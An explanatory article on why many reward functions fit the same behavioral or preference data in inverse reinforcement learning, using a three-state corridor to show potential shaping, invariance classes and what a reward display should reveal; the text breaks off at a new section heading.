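# What to Show People of a Learned Reward When Many Rewards Explain the Same Behavior

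## Why data never fix a learned reward

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each step an agent can take. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, this rule defines the task, because the program searches for the behavior that collects the most reward. Sometimes a person can write the rule in one line, as in chess, where a win earns 1, a loss −1, and a draw 0. Rawat and Rust (2026) note in their survey, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that nobody has a one-line rule for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. For tasks like these, researchers have a program infer the reward from what people do or from which of two outcomes they prefer.

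Someone should check a learned reward before an agent starts acting on it. This is hard because many reward functions fit the same data equally well, however much data there is, a problem called non-identifiability. Many of these functions also lead to exactly the same behavior. A person reading through a learned reward may therefore object to a number that has no effect on what the agent does, or overlook a small one that completely changes the agent's behavior.

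### States, returns and policies

Reinforcement learning usually models the world as a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is in some state, takes an available action, and moves to a next state. The next state may be random, but its probability depends only on the current state and action. The reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each combination of state, action and next state.

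A corridor with three states, Start, Door and Goal, is enough to show this. The agent can advance, which moves it from Start to Door or from Door to Goal, or wait, which leaves it where it is. Goal is terminal, so the agent gets no more reward after reaching it. The designer wants the agent to reach Goal soon. The true reward, T, gives 1 for the step from Door to Goal and 0 for every other step.

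The return of a course of behavior is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number below 1:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

In the corridor, the discount factor γ is 0.9. An agent that advances twice from Start gets 0 on the first step and 1 on the second, so its return is 0.9. If it waits one step first, its return drops to 0.81. This drop comes entirely from the discount, since T contains no penalty for waiting. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state, possibly with some randomness, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return. Under T, the optimal policy is to advance at both Start and Door.

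### Two ways to learn a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) reverses the usual problem by looking for a reward function that the given behavior maximizes. This requires an assumption about how reward leads to action. The simplest is that the demonstrator acts optimally. Real people don't, so many methods assume that the demonstrator picks better actions more often, with a probability proportional to exp(β × value), where value is the expected return after taking the action and β is how sharply choice follows value. Machine learning researchers call this a softmax demonstrator.

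Economists worked on the same problem for decades under the name dynamic discrete choice, and Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two fields' standard models coincide. Kang's examples of users include a labor economist studying how workers choose between job offers, a health economist studying how physicians trade risk against benefit, and an engineer studying how expert pilots fly a helicopter. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where a team inferred travelers' route preferences from 110 million trips. That reward function has 360 million parameters, too many for a person to review individually.

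The other route starts from comparisons. A person sees two stretches of behavior and says which is better. People make mistakes, and the usual model makes mistakes likelier when the two returns are close. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, with returns as the scores:

P(person prefers 2 to 1) = exp(βG₂) / [exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)]

Under T, an episode that goes straight to Goal has return 0.9, and one that never leaves Start has return 0. By the formula, a person choosing between them picks the first 71 percent of the time when β is 1 and 99 percent of the time when β is 5. Fitting a reward means adjusting its numbers to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

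### Why look at the reward and not at the agent

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, see serious drawbacks in relying on the obvious check on a learned reward, which is to train an agent on it and watch how the agent behaves. Training can take a lot of computation in a complex environment, which makes it slow to compare several candidate rewards. When the trained agent does badly, its behavior alone does not show whether the fault lies in the reward or in the training. People also often learn a reward instead of copying the behavior directly because they want to reuse the reward in new environments, and it is often hard even to list those environments, let alone train an agent in each.

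Some users of a learned reward have no agent to watch. Kang's health economist wants to learn how physicians trade off risk and benefit, and has no plan to build an artificial physician. If other trade-offs explain the physicians' decisions equally well, the economist cannot find the right one by observing more decisions.

### The all-zero reward and other perfect fits

Ng and Russell immediately ran into this problem because a reward function that gives 0 for every step fits any demonstration perfectly. Under that reward, every policy has return 0, so all policies, including the demonstrator's, are optimal.

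The algebra behind this is short. For a world with finitely many states, and a reward that depends only on the state, Ng and Russell proved that a policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on this theorem. R is the list of rewards, one per state. P_π and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the agent follows π and when it takes action a, and I is the identity matrix. The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the return from each state under π, so the inequality holds when no other action would do better in any state. A reward of zero in every state always satisfies the inequality, because setting R = 0 reduces it to 0 ≥ 0.

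In the corridor, where rewards attach to steps, the same kind of test comes down to two conditions. Waiting at Door forever is worth 10 times the reward for one wait there, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … adds up to 10. So leaving Door is optimal when

reward for leaving Door ≥ 10 × reward for waiting at Door,

and, given that, advancing from Start is optimal when

reward for entering Door + 0.9 × reward for leaving it ≥ 10 × reward for waiting at Start.

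A demonstrator who walks straight to Goal shows only that both conditions hold, which gives two inequalities in four unknown numbers. T satisfies them, but so do all zeros and infinitely many other combinations. More demonstrations of the same walk would not add a third condition.

Amin and Singh usefully distinguish two sorts of ambiguity. The first comes partly from the particular environment and would shrink if the learner could see the same demonstrator act in other environments. The second would remain even then, because the all-zero reward is consistent with any behavior, and no behavior reveals whether the rewards are in dollars or cents. They argue that this second sort is in some ways superficial. That seems right for predicting behavior, but it is less comforting for a person looking at the numbers, which can differ even when the rewards explain the same behavior.

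The zero reward is an extreme case, and the problem does not come entirely from assuming a perfectly optimal demonstrator. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2021) point out that a constant reward no longer explains all behavior if the demonstrator follows the maximum-entropy model, a version of softmax. With nothing to gain, such an agent would choose as randomly as possible, so any visible preference rules out the zero reward.

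Another reward takes its place, though. Suppose the demonstrator advances 90 percent of the time and waits 10 percent of the time, in both states. The logarithms of those probabilities, −0.11 for advancing and −2.30 for waiting, can serve as a reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves that this construction always fits the behavior of a softmax demonstrator as well as the true reward does. The exponentials of these rewards are the action probabilities, which add up to 1 in each state, so every state has a future value of exactly 0. The demonstrator therefore chooses by immediate reward alone, which reproduces the 90 and 10 percent probabilities. This reward fits the behavior perfectly but only restates the policy, so a person who saw it would learn nothing about Goal.

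Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, consider the three usual models of the demonstrator, one optimal and two of the softmax type. Under each model, many rewards fit the same behavior, and the literature calls them the feasible set. More observations would not reduce this set to a single reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, stress that the reward stays undetermined even for someone who knows the optimal behavior perfectly.

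Because many rewards fit the same data, every learning algorithm needs a rule for choosing one. Ng and Russell preferred rewards under which the observed policy performs much better than the alternatives. They also penalized large rewards, which, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, pushes most of them to zero. Among later methods, maximum-entropy methods add as few assumptions as possible beyond the data, and Bayesian methods start from a prior over rewards. A learned reward therefore depends on both the data and the rule, and a person looking at its numbers can't tell which of the two each number came from.

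### Potential shaping

Much of this freedom has a simple description. Choose any function Φ (phi) that gives a number to each state, its potential, with Φ equal to zero at terminal states. Then replace the reward R by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is potential shaping. The individual numbers can change as wildly as one likes, because Φ can be anything. The returns hardly change. Follow the agent through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, and add up the extra terms with their discounts:

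[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second takes γΦ(s₁) away again. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third takes that away. Everything in the middle cancels, the way the sections of a pocket telescope slide into one another (hence "telescoping sum"), and two end pieces survive:

G′ = G + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If the agent has reached a terminal state, Φ(sₙ) is zero. If it goes on forever, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks toward zero because γⁿ does. Either way, the new return is G − Φ(s₀), so the return changes by the same amount for all behavior that starts in the same state. This requires Φ to be zero at terminal states. Otherwise, γⁿΦ(sₙ) would remain in the return when an episode ended, and the agent could gain extra reward by choosing where and when to stop.

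The cancellation works for each course of behavior, so it also works for averages over random outcomes. The expected return of every policy from state s therefore shifts by the same −Φ(s), which leaves the order of policies unchanged. Within each state, the value of every action also shifts by the same amount, so an action's advantage, the gap between its value and the best action's, doesn't change.

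In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that shaping never changes the optimal policies. They also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, shaping and multiplying all rewards by a positive constant are the only changes guaranteed to preserve those policies.

The shaping theorem was meant for people who design rewards and add small bonuses to speed up training. It also implies that people who learn rewards can't detect shaping from behavior, because shaping leaves behavior unchanged. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, in one fixed environment, a softmax demonstrator's behavior determines the reward only up to potential shaping and changes on events that never occur under that behavior. The reward made of logarithms is also a case of shaping. Rawat and Rust calculate that it equals the true reward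 plus γ times the expected value of the next state, minus the value of the present state, so the potential is the value the demonstrator assigns to each state.

### Two learned rewards for the corridor

Suppose two learning programs return rewards A and B for the corridor. A is T with potential shaping, where Φ(Door) is −10 and Φ is zero elsewhere. B is the same as T except that it gives 0.15 for waiting at Door.

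| Step | T | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start → Door (advance) | 0 | −9 | 0 |
| Start → Start (wait) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Door → Goal (advance) | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Door → Door (wait) | 0 | 1 | 0.15 |

The entries for A follow from the formula. Entering Door adds 0.9 × (−10) = −9. Leaving it adds 10 to T's 1. Waiting there adds 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1.

Judged by the returns, B is more worrying than A, even though A looks worse in the columns. A has a heavy penalty on the first step toward Goal and a steady reward for standing at Door, while B looks almost identical to T.

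| Course of behavior | T | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Start: advance twice | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| From Start: wait forever | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| From Start: advance, then wait at Door forever | 0 | 0 | 1.35 |
| From Door: leave at once | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| From Door: wait once, then leave | 0.9 | 10.9 | 1.05 |
| From Door: wait forever | 0 | 10 | 1.5 |

From Start, A and T give the same return on every line, since Φ(Start) is zero. The agent takes a penalty of 9 on the way in but gets it back later: −9 + 0.9 × 11 = 0.9. From Door, every return is 10 higher under A than under T whatever the agent does, so the extra 10 gives it no reason to act differently. Waiting once lowers the return by 0.1 under either reward. The 1 received per wait only makes up for the delay in collecting the extra 10 at the exit. The optimal policy under A is therefore to advance twice.

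Under B, an agent at Door can leave and get 1, or stay and collect 0.15 at every step, for a discounted total of 0.15/(1 − 0.9) = 1.5. It therefore never leaves. Under the true reward it gets 0 instead of the 0.9 it could have had, so the regret of optimizing B is 0.9.

A's entries differ from T's by 20 in total and B's by only 0.15, so the size of the change doesn't explain the difference in their effects. Some small bonuses for waiting are harmless. At 0.05 per wait, waiting forever is worth only 0.5, and the agent still goes to Goal. The agent's choice changes at 0.1. Even the full 0.15 would be harmless if it came with −1.35 for entering Door and an extra 1.5 for leaving, because those three changes are potential shaping with Φ(Door) = −1.5. So a reader cannot tell whether the entry for waiting at Door matters without considering how it combines with the other entries.

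### False alarms and misses

A false alarm occurs when a viewer objects to a feature of the displayed reward that has no effect on behavior, such as rejecting A because it "punishes progress." A miss occurs when a viewer fails to notice a feature that does change behavior, as someone who approves B has done. Both terms depend on what the reward is for. A's numbers are harmless for finding the best policy in this corridor, but a harmless difference can matter when the setting changes.

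Neither is specific to the three-state toy example. Jenner and Gleave drew a reward on a 10-by-10 grid, worth 1 on a single goal square and 0 everywhere else, which is easy to read. They then added shaping based on the distance to the goal, which left the optimal behavior unchanged but, in their judgment, made the picture much harder to understand. They didn't test this on viewers, but mistakes are probably harder to find in a page of nonzero numbers than in a picture with only one.

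A well-known experiment used a reward similar to B. Klassen (2016) describes it in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 theorem. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal and did not punish it for riding away. Each number in that reward looked sensible, but the program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point, collecting the bonus whenever it moved toward the goal. If the bonus had been a difference of potentials, the program would have lost that reward when it rode away again, and circling would have gained it nothing.

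Watching the trained agent would have prevented both mistakes in the corridor. Agents trained to the optimum on A and on T behave identically, so a viewer would have nothing to object to, and an agent trained on B visibly stands at Door. The case for inspecting the reward is that it can take fewer resources and cover more situations than watching the agent, and a display has to be judged against that simple alternative.

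More data would help with B but mostly not with A. B fails the first of the corridor's two conditions, since 1 is less than 10 × 0.15. If the program assumes an optimal demonstrator and fits the data exactly, a single demonstration of leaving Door therefore rules B out. A meets both conditions, since 11 ≥ 10 × 1 and 0.9 ≥ 0. Comparisons of whole episodes give the same pattern. With β at 1, people whose judgments follow T prefer going to Goal over stopping at Door forever 71 percent of the time. A also predicts 71 percent, while B predicts 39 percent. The program can end up with a reward like B only where the fit is loose, for instance when hardly any of the compared episodes show an agent waiting at Door.

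Comparisons of arbitrary fragments of behavior, down to single steps, are the one exception to this, at least in theory. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows that unlimited data of this kind determine the reward for every step that can occur, whereas unlimited comparisons of whole episodes can't rule out shaping whose potential is the same in every starting state. In the corridor, for example, people could compare a single step from Start to Door with a single wait at Start. Under T both score 0, so people should split evenly. Under A the step scores −9 and the wait 0, so people should choose the step only about once in 8,000 times.

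The result requires infinite data, and Skalse and colleagues warn that it depends very heavily on the exact form of the noise. It also requires a known β, because the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the product of β and the return. Finally, it assumes that people judge a fragment by the reward inside it. Jenner and Gleave suspect that they don't, since people tend to give credit for progress before any goal is within reach. Someone who cares only about arriving at Goal will probably still prefer the clip of the agent walking to Door to the one of it standing still. Fragment comparisons from such a person would determine one reward, a shaped version of T.

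## Which changes to a reward leave behavior the same

A program may learn a shaped version of T instead of T. Whether this matters depends on how someone wants to use the reward. Skalse and colleagues turned this idea into a general test of whether rewards that fit the data equally well are also interchangeable for the intended use.

### Sorting rewards into classes

A reward for the corridor assigns a number to each of the four steps that can happen, so the possible rewards form a four-dimensional space. Any source of data divides that space into classes. Two rewards are in the same class if they would produce exactly the same data, however much the learner collected. A use of the reward also divides the space into classes. For someone who only wants an optimal policy, two rewards are in the same class if they have the same optimal policies.

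Write f(R) for the data that a reward R would produce, and g(R) for the result that someone wants to compute from R. The ambiguity in the data is harmless exactly when, for every pair of rewards,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

Any two rewards that explain the same data must also give the same result when used. The learner can then pick any reward that fits the data, by any rule, and get the same result as with the true reward. If even one such pair gives different results, a learner can fit the data perfectly and still get the wrong result.

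Ambiguity also carries over from one calculation to the next. If two rewards give every action the same value, anything a method then computes from those values will be the same for both rewards.

### A catalogue of changes

Skalse and colleagues describe the classes by listing the changes that keep a reward inside its class. One such change is potential shaping, which turned T into A. Another is positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number. For example, 100T gives a reward of 100 for reaching Goal, and an optimal agent behaves the same way under it as under T.

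Successor redistribution requires random transitions. Suppose the floor at Door is slippery, so that advancing takes the agent to Goal 80 percent of the time and leaves it at Door the other 20 percent. If the reward is 1 for arriving and 0 for slipping, advancing earns 0.8 on average. A reward of 0 for arriving and 4 for slipping has the same average, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. A person reading the second reward would probably think the designer wants the agent to slip. But the agent can only choose whether to advance, and advancing earns the same average under both rewards.

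Averaging over the next states removes this false alarm, because both rewards then become the same single entry, 0.8 for advancing at Door. Many learning programs only consider rewards that depend on the state and action alone, so redistribution can't arise in them. The average is equivalent to the original reward only while the probabilities of the next states stay the same.

Masking means changing the reward freely on some set of steps. This has no effect on behavior if the steps are impossible. For example, the agent can't get from Start to Goal in one step, so the reward for that step could be −1,000. Masking also has no effect if the steps are possible but the agent can never reach them from where episodes begin. If every episode began at Door, the agent could never get back to Start, so a reward of 1,000 for waiting there would make no difference.

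An optimality-preserving transformation allows much more. Choose any number Ψ(s) for each state, to serve as its new optimal value. Then choose new rewards R′ so that, for every action,

expected value of [R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality for the actions that were optimal before and strict inequality for all others. The formula doesn't limit how far the other actions fall short. For example, let C be the same as T except that waiting at Door costs 3. With Ψ at 0.9 for Start, 1 for Door and 0 for Goal, leaving Door gives exactly 1, while waiting there gives −3 + 0.9 × 1 = −2.1. At Start, advancing gives 0.9 and waiting 0.81, as under T. The optimal policy under C is still to advance twice.

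Finally, a zero-preserving monotonic transformation keeps the order of the individual rewards and leaves zeros at zero. It is the only change in this catalogue that can alter what an optimal agent does. The rewards in B are 0, 0.15 and 1. Replacing 0.15 with 0.05 keeps them in order, but the optimal agent now goes to Goal instead of standing at Door. The catalogue includes this transformation because some kinds of data can't be used to detect it.

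### What each kind of data determines

The table gives the results that Skalse and colleagues proved for unlimited data from a source that behaves exactly as the learner assumes. The learner can't detect the listed changes to the reward, alone or in combination.

| What the learner observes | Changes it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Full policy of a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy demonstrator | Potential shaping; successor redistribution |
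| Episodes from such a demonstrator | The same, plus masking of unreachable steps |
| Every optimal action in every state | Optimality-preserving transformations |
| Exact returns of whole episodes | Shaping with Φ zero in all starting states; masking of unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Masking of impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Shaping with Φ equal in all starting states; masking of unreachable steps |
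| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Positive scaling; masking of impossible steps; in some environments, every zero-preserving monotonic transformation |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole episodes | At least shaping with Φ equal in all starting states, positive scaling, and masking of unreachable steps |
| Preferences between lotteries over episodes | Shaping with Φ equal in all starting states; positive scaling; masking of unreachable steps |

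The full list of reward changes that leave noiseless comparisons of whole episodes the same is not yet known. According to Skalse and colleagues, it is longer in some environments than the list given here.

### Demonstrations

The two demonstrators in the top row are both softmax, but they look ahead differently. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator rates each action by the return it would bring if every later choice were optimal. A maximum-entropy demonstrator maximizes return plus a bonus for acting randomly, so its ratings account for its own later randomness. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with a choice between a direct train and a slightly faster route with several connections. Someone prone to mistakes may prefer the direct train, although a perfect traveler would take the faster route.

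For the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, the proof works backward from choices to rewards. The logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities, divided by β, equals the difference between their values. Under T, waiting at Door is 0.1 worse than leaving, so with β at 1 the demonstrator leaves 52 percent of the time. From that frequency, a learner can recover the 0.1 difference but not the value of being at Door, because that value raises or lowers the values of both actions equally.

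Suppose two rewards have the same advantages everywhere, and let Φ be the first reward's state values minus the second's. Shaping the first reward with Φ gives it the same action values as the second, and any remaining difference between the rewards must be successor redistribution. For example, Door has an optimal value of 1 under T and 11 under A, so Φ at Door is 1 − 11 = −10, which is the potential used to produce A.

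Kang traces a version of this theorem to a 2002 paper by the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar. The usual remedy in econometrics is to assume the reward of one action in each state. In a well-known model of when to replace bus engines, that action is replacing the engine, and its cost is part of the model's specification. Fixing these rewards makes all the others unique, but the others are correct only if the assumed ones are. If the true reward were C and an analyst set the reward for waiting to 0 in both states, the result would be −27 for entering Door and 31 for leaving it. These numbers would give the right behavior, but a reader couldn't tell from them that the true reward penalizes waiting at Door.

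Optimal demonstrators reveal less than Boltzmann-rational ones about the actions they avoid. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator leaves Door 96 percent of the time under C and 52 percent of the time under T, so a learner can tell C from T. An optimal demonstrator leaves Door every time under both.

The row for optimal actions also assumes that the demonstrator takes every optimal action at least occasionally. That assumption rules out the all-zero reward, because under it such a demonstrator would sometimes wait. Skalse and Abate proved that under any other rule for choosing among equally good actions, the data can be too ambiguous even to recover the optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may be demanding but consider the error fairly mild when it fails. If the demonstrator habitually ignores an equally good action, the learner will underrate that action but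 will not mistake a bad action for a good one.

A learner that sees an optimal demonstrator's episodes but not its whole policy has even less information about the states the demonstrator never visits. For example, a reward could give −1,000 for entering a side room off Door and then 100 for each step inside, forever, for a discounted total of 1,000. Going in is worth −1,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = −100, so an optimal agent walks past. The demonstrations fit this reward as well as they fit T, although a person reading it would surely ask about the room.

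### Why mistakes help

Surprisingly, comparisons reveal more about a reward when the person making them sometimes makes mistakes. According to the theorems, noisy comparisons of fragments determine the reward of every possible step, while noiseless ones leave at least its scale undetermined.

The proof for noisy comparisons sets a single step against an empty fragment, in which nothing happens and the return is 0. If P is the probability that a person prefers the step, the Bradley–Terry formula can be solved for the reward:

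R(s, a, s′) = (1/β) × log[P / (1 − P)].

With β at 1, a step that people prefer to nothing 73 percent of the time has a reward of 1. The frequency of mistakes therefore measures the size of the reward. A perfect judge would prefer the step every time, whether its reward was 1 or 1,000.

The lost information can change the best policy when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe action that gives a reward of 1 and a risky one that gives x half the time and 0 otherwise. The risky action is better only if x is above 2. A perfect judge who compares recordings of the outcomes will prefer x to 1 and 1 to 0 whether x is 1.5 or 3. Changing 1.5 to 3 is a zero-preserving monotonic transformation, and no number of such comparisons can reveal it. A judge with Bradley–Terry noise and β at 1, however, picks x over 1 in 62 percent of cases if x is 1.5 and in 88 percent if x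 is 3.

Long fragments can sometimes make up for the missing information. In the original corridor, eleven waits at Door are worth 1.03 under B, more than the 1 for leaving. If each wait gave a reward of 0.05, no number of waits would be worth more than 0.5. A perfect judge's comparisons of fragments of that length would therefore reveal whether the reward for waiting is 0.15 or 0.05, although comparisons of single steps would not.

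Another way to recover sizes without noise is to ask people to choose between lotteries, which give chances of different episodes. Someone who prefers a half chance of x, and otherwise 0, to a certain 1 has shown that x is above 2. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that consistent preferences between lotteries fix a person's utilities except for their scale and an added constant. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for rewards, adding a constant to every episode's return corresponds to shaping with the same potential in every starting state, together with masking of unreachable steps.

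The benefit comes from errors that become rarer as the gap in return grows, so this is not a reason to prefer careless judges. A judge who picked the worse option 10 percent of the time regardless of the gap would choose x over 1 in 90 percent of cases for any x above 1, so those rates would give no information about the size of x. The proof also relies on comparisons that are hard to set up, since it is unclear what an empty fragment would look like to a viewer. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens when fragments must have a minimum length.

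### Matching data to uses

Most of these sources are enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment. With exact returns, noisy comparisons of either kind, or demonstrations from any of the three types of demonstrator, all the rewards that fit the data have the same optimal policies. Noiseless comparisons are not enough in some environments, as the risky choice illustrates.

Some sources even reveal differences that no policy depends on. Suppose episodes can begin at either Start or Door, and people compare the best episode from each. Under T, the returns are 0.9 and 1, so with β at 1 people choose the Door episode 52 percent of the time. Under A, the returns are 0.9 and 11, so they would choose it almost always. Such comparisons can rule out A, but that doesn't improve the agent's behavior because the agent doesn't choose where it starts.

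Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two sources of data about a reward reduces the ambiguity whenever neither contains all the information in the other. For example, a table of exact action values would reveal shaping but not successor redistribution, while exact returns of whole episodes would reveal redistribution among reachable steps but not shaping with Φ zero in the starting states. Skalse and colleagues add that most sources miss similar changes within a single environment, and suggest that data from several environments could help more.

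### The same best policy, a different ranking

T and C have the same optimal policy but rank other policies differently. Consider an agent that advances or waits with equal probability in both states. From Start, its expected return is 0.74 under T and −1.49 under C, because C penalizes every wait at Door. An agent that never leaves Start gets 0 under both rewards, so it ranks below the first agent under T and above it under C.

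This matters when training stops before it reaches the optimum. Skalse and colleagues point out that practical learning programs often aren't guaranteed to find the best policy, so it may be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies. If a program had to choose between the hesitant agent and the motionless one, C would lead it to choose the motionless one, which never reaches Goal.

The 2023 paper did not establish exactly which changes preserve the ranking of all policies. Skalse and Abate show that, in finite environments where every state is reachable, two rewards rank all policies identically if and only if they differ by potential shaping, successor redistribution and positive scaling. Two rewards have the same optimal policies if and only if they differ by an optimality-preserving transformation.

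| Reward | Same optimal policy as T? | Same ranking of policies? | Same softmax behavior at the same β? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (shaped T) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 100T | Yes | Yes | No |
| C (waiting at Door costs 3) | Yes | No | No |
| B (waiting at Door pays 0.15) | No | No | No |

Softmax demonstrations contain enough information to recover the ranking. Skalse and Abate also proved that a learner using the Boltzmann-rational model can still recover the ranking if it assumes the wrong β, but not if its model of the demonstrator is wrong in any other way. If the true β is 2 and the learner assumes 1, it will learn 2T instead of T, and both rank all policies in the same order.

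An observer generally can't recover the ranking of policies from optimal demonstrations. With one state and three actions worth 1, 0.5 and 0, the observer sees only the best action, so swapping the values of the other two would change the ranking but not the demonstrations. Optimal demonstrations always suffice only when there is one state and two actions. A policy is then the frequency of choosing the better action, so knowing which action is better determines the whole ranking. In larger environments, optimal demonstrations suffice only in special cases, such as when every action is optimal in every state. Skalse and Abate expect the remaining ambiguity to be large in most cases, because two rewards with the same optimal policies can rank the other policies very differently.

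### Continuous states and a test for differences

All of these theorems assume finitely many states and actions, but a robot arm has a continuous range of positions and speeds. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result for maximum-entropy demonstrators to continuous spaces, for episodes of a fixed length. In such episodes, the potential may differ at each time step. In a continuous space, a step can be possible in principle and still have probability zero, so behavior doesn't reveal changes to its reward. For example, if a robot has zero probability of stopping at one exact point, the reward there could be a million without affecting what the robot does.

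The proof provides a test for whether two rewards produce the same behavior, which is to subtract one from the other and treat the difference as a reward. The demonstrator behaves the same under both rewards exactly when this difference gives no action an advantage over any other, apart from events of probability zero.

The same arithmetic works in the corridor. A minus T is −9 for entering Door, 10 for leaving it, 1 for waiting there and 0 for waiting at Start. An agent rewarded only with these differences would get 10 at Door by leaving, and 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 by waiting a step first. At Start it would get −9 + 0.9 × 10 = 0 by advancing and 0 by waiting. It has no reason to prefer one action over another, so A passes. C minus T is −3 for waiting at Door and 0 for every other action. This gives the agent a reason to leave Door, so C fails. The test is stricter than necessary for someone who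 cares only about the optimal policy.

For rewards that are weighted sums of features, the 2026 paper also shows how to find the changes to the weights that don't affect behavior. They are the directions in which the fitting error has zero curvature, and they don't depend on the current weights. For instance, if one feature is itself a shaping term, such as a bonus for progress that the agent loses when it retreats, then its weight can take any value without changing behavior. A viewer could mistake a large weight on that feature for a sign that progress is important, when the number is arbitrary.

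### What a display has to specify

A display of a reward is computed from the reward, so it also sorts rewards into classes. Two rewards are in the same class if they look identical on the screen. A viewer may raise a false alarm when two rewards look different but are equivalent for the intended use. If the rewards look identical but differ for that use, even the most careful viewer will miss the difference.

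The raw table of numbers shows every difference between rewards, but it makes A look alarming. A map of the optimal actions looks the same for T, A and C. This map suits someone who will run a fully trained agent in this corridor, but it hides the penalty of 3, which could leave the agent stuck at Start if the training budget runs out early.

The label "irrelevant to the policy" is therefore incomplete. It could mean that a number has no effect on the best policy, or that it has no effect on how any two policies compare. C's penalty is irrelevant only in the first sense. Even knowing how all policies rank isn't enough for every purpose. Kang mentions a marketing analyst who wants to predict how customers will respond to a new offer. The analyst can't treat T and 100T as the same reward unless β changes to compensate.

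When nobody knows how a reward will be used to train an agent, the ranking of policies is probably the safer standard. Rewards that rank all policies alike always have the same optimal policies, but the converse often does not hold. This standard produces more false alarms, because viewers will see numbers like C's penalty even when the agent is certain to reach the optimum. A label can reduce these false alarms by naming the use, the environment and the discount factor: "Changing this penalty to zero would not change the best policy in this corridor at γ = 0.9, but it could change which of two imperfect policies scores higher."

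## When a harmless difference starts to matter

People often infer a reward because they plan to change something. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, so past data contain little information about how drivers would act under a lower one. Rawat and Rust describe how economists inferred car owners' preferences under the high tax and then used them to simulate other tax rates. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel made most citizens better off, raised revenue and cut emissions. The accuracy of this forecast depends on how well the inferred preferences hold under taxes that nobody in the data paid.

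Two rewards that are equivalent under one set of conditions may not be equivalent under another. Equivalence depends on the transition probabilities, the states the agent can reach, the discount factor and whether training finds the best policy. If any of these changes, a difference that a display left out as irrelevant can determine what the agent does.

### New odds

Suppose an action leads to outcome x or outcome y with equal probability. One learned reward gives 1 for either outcome, and another gives 10 for x and −8 for y. Both average 1, so demonstrations in this environment can't distinguish them, and a display that averages over outcomes shows the same entry for both. If the probability of x rises to 0.9, the action is still worth 1 under the first reward, but 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 8 = 8.2 under the second. If the probability of x falls to 0.1 instead, the action is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9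 × 8 = −6.2 under the second reward.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this effect has no limit. For any true reward and any choice of target values for each action in each state, some other reward is equivalent to the true one by successor redistribution in the old environment, but its averages in the new environment equal the targets wherever the transition probabilities differ. Data that can't be used to detect redistribution, including demonstrations from all three standard types of demonstrator, therefore leave the learned reward essentially arbitrary in those places.

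The proof solves two equations for each action. In the example, the old environment requires 0.5x + 0.5y = 1, and the new one requires 0.9x + 0.1y to equal the target. Two different sets of probabilities always give independent equations, so a solution exists. For a target of −100, the solution is x = −125.25 and y = 127.25.

When the probabilities change less, it takes larger rewards to produce the same average. If the probability of x rises only to 0.51, reaching −100 takes rewards of −5,049 and 5,051, whereas the pair (10, −8) would average 1.18. A learning program that keeps rewards small therefore limits the damage from small changes in probability, although the theorem assumes no such limit.

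The best behavior can even reverse. Skalse and Abate describe a grid with a slippery floor, where an agent that tries to go right is equally likely to land directly to the right, diagonally up and to the right, or diagonally down and to the right. One reward might give 1 for each of these landings. Another might give −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. On a dry floor the agent always lands directly to the right, so going right gives 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second. Someone who trains a robot in a simulator that is slightly more slippery than the real floor could have this problem. A display could warn of it by showing the range behind each average, such as "1 on average, from −1 to 2."

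### States the data never covered

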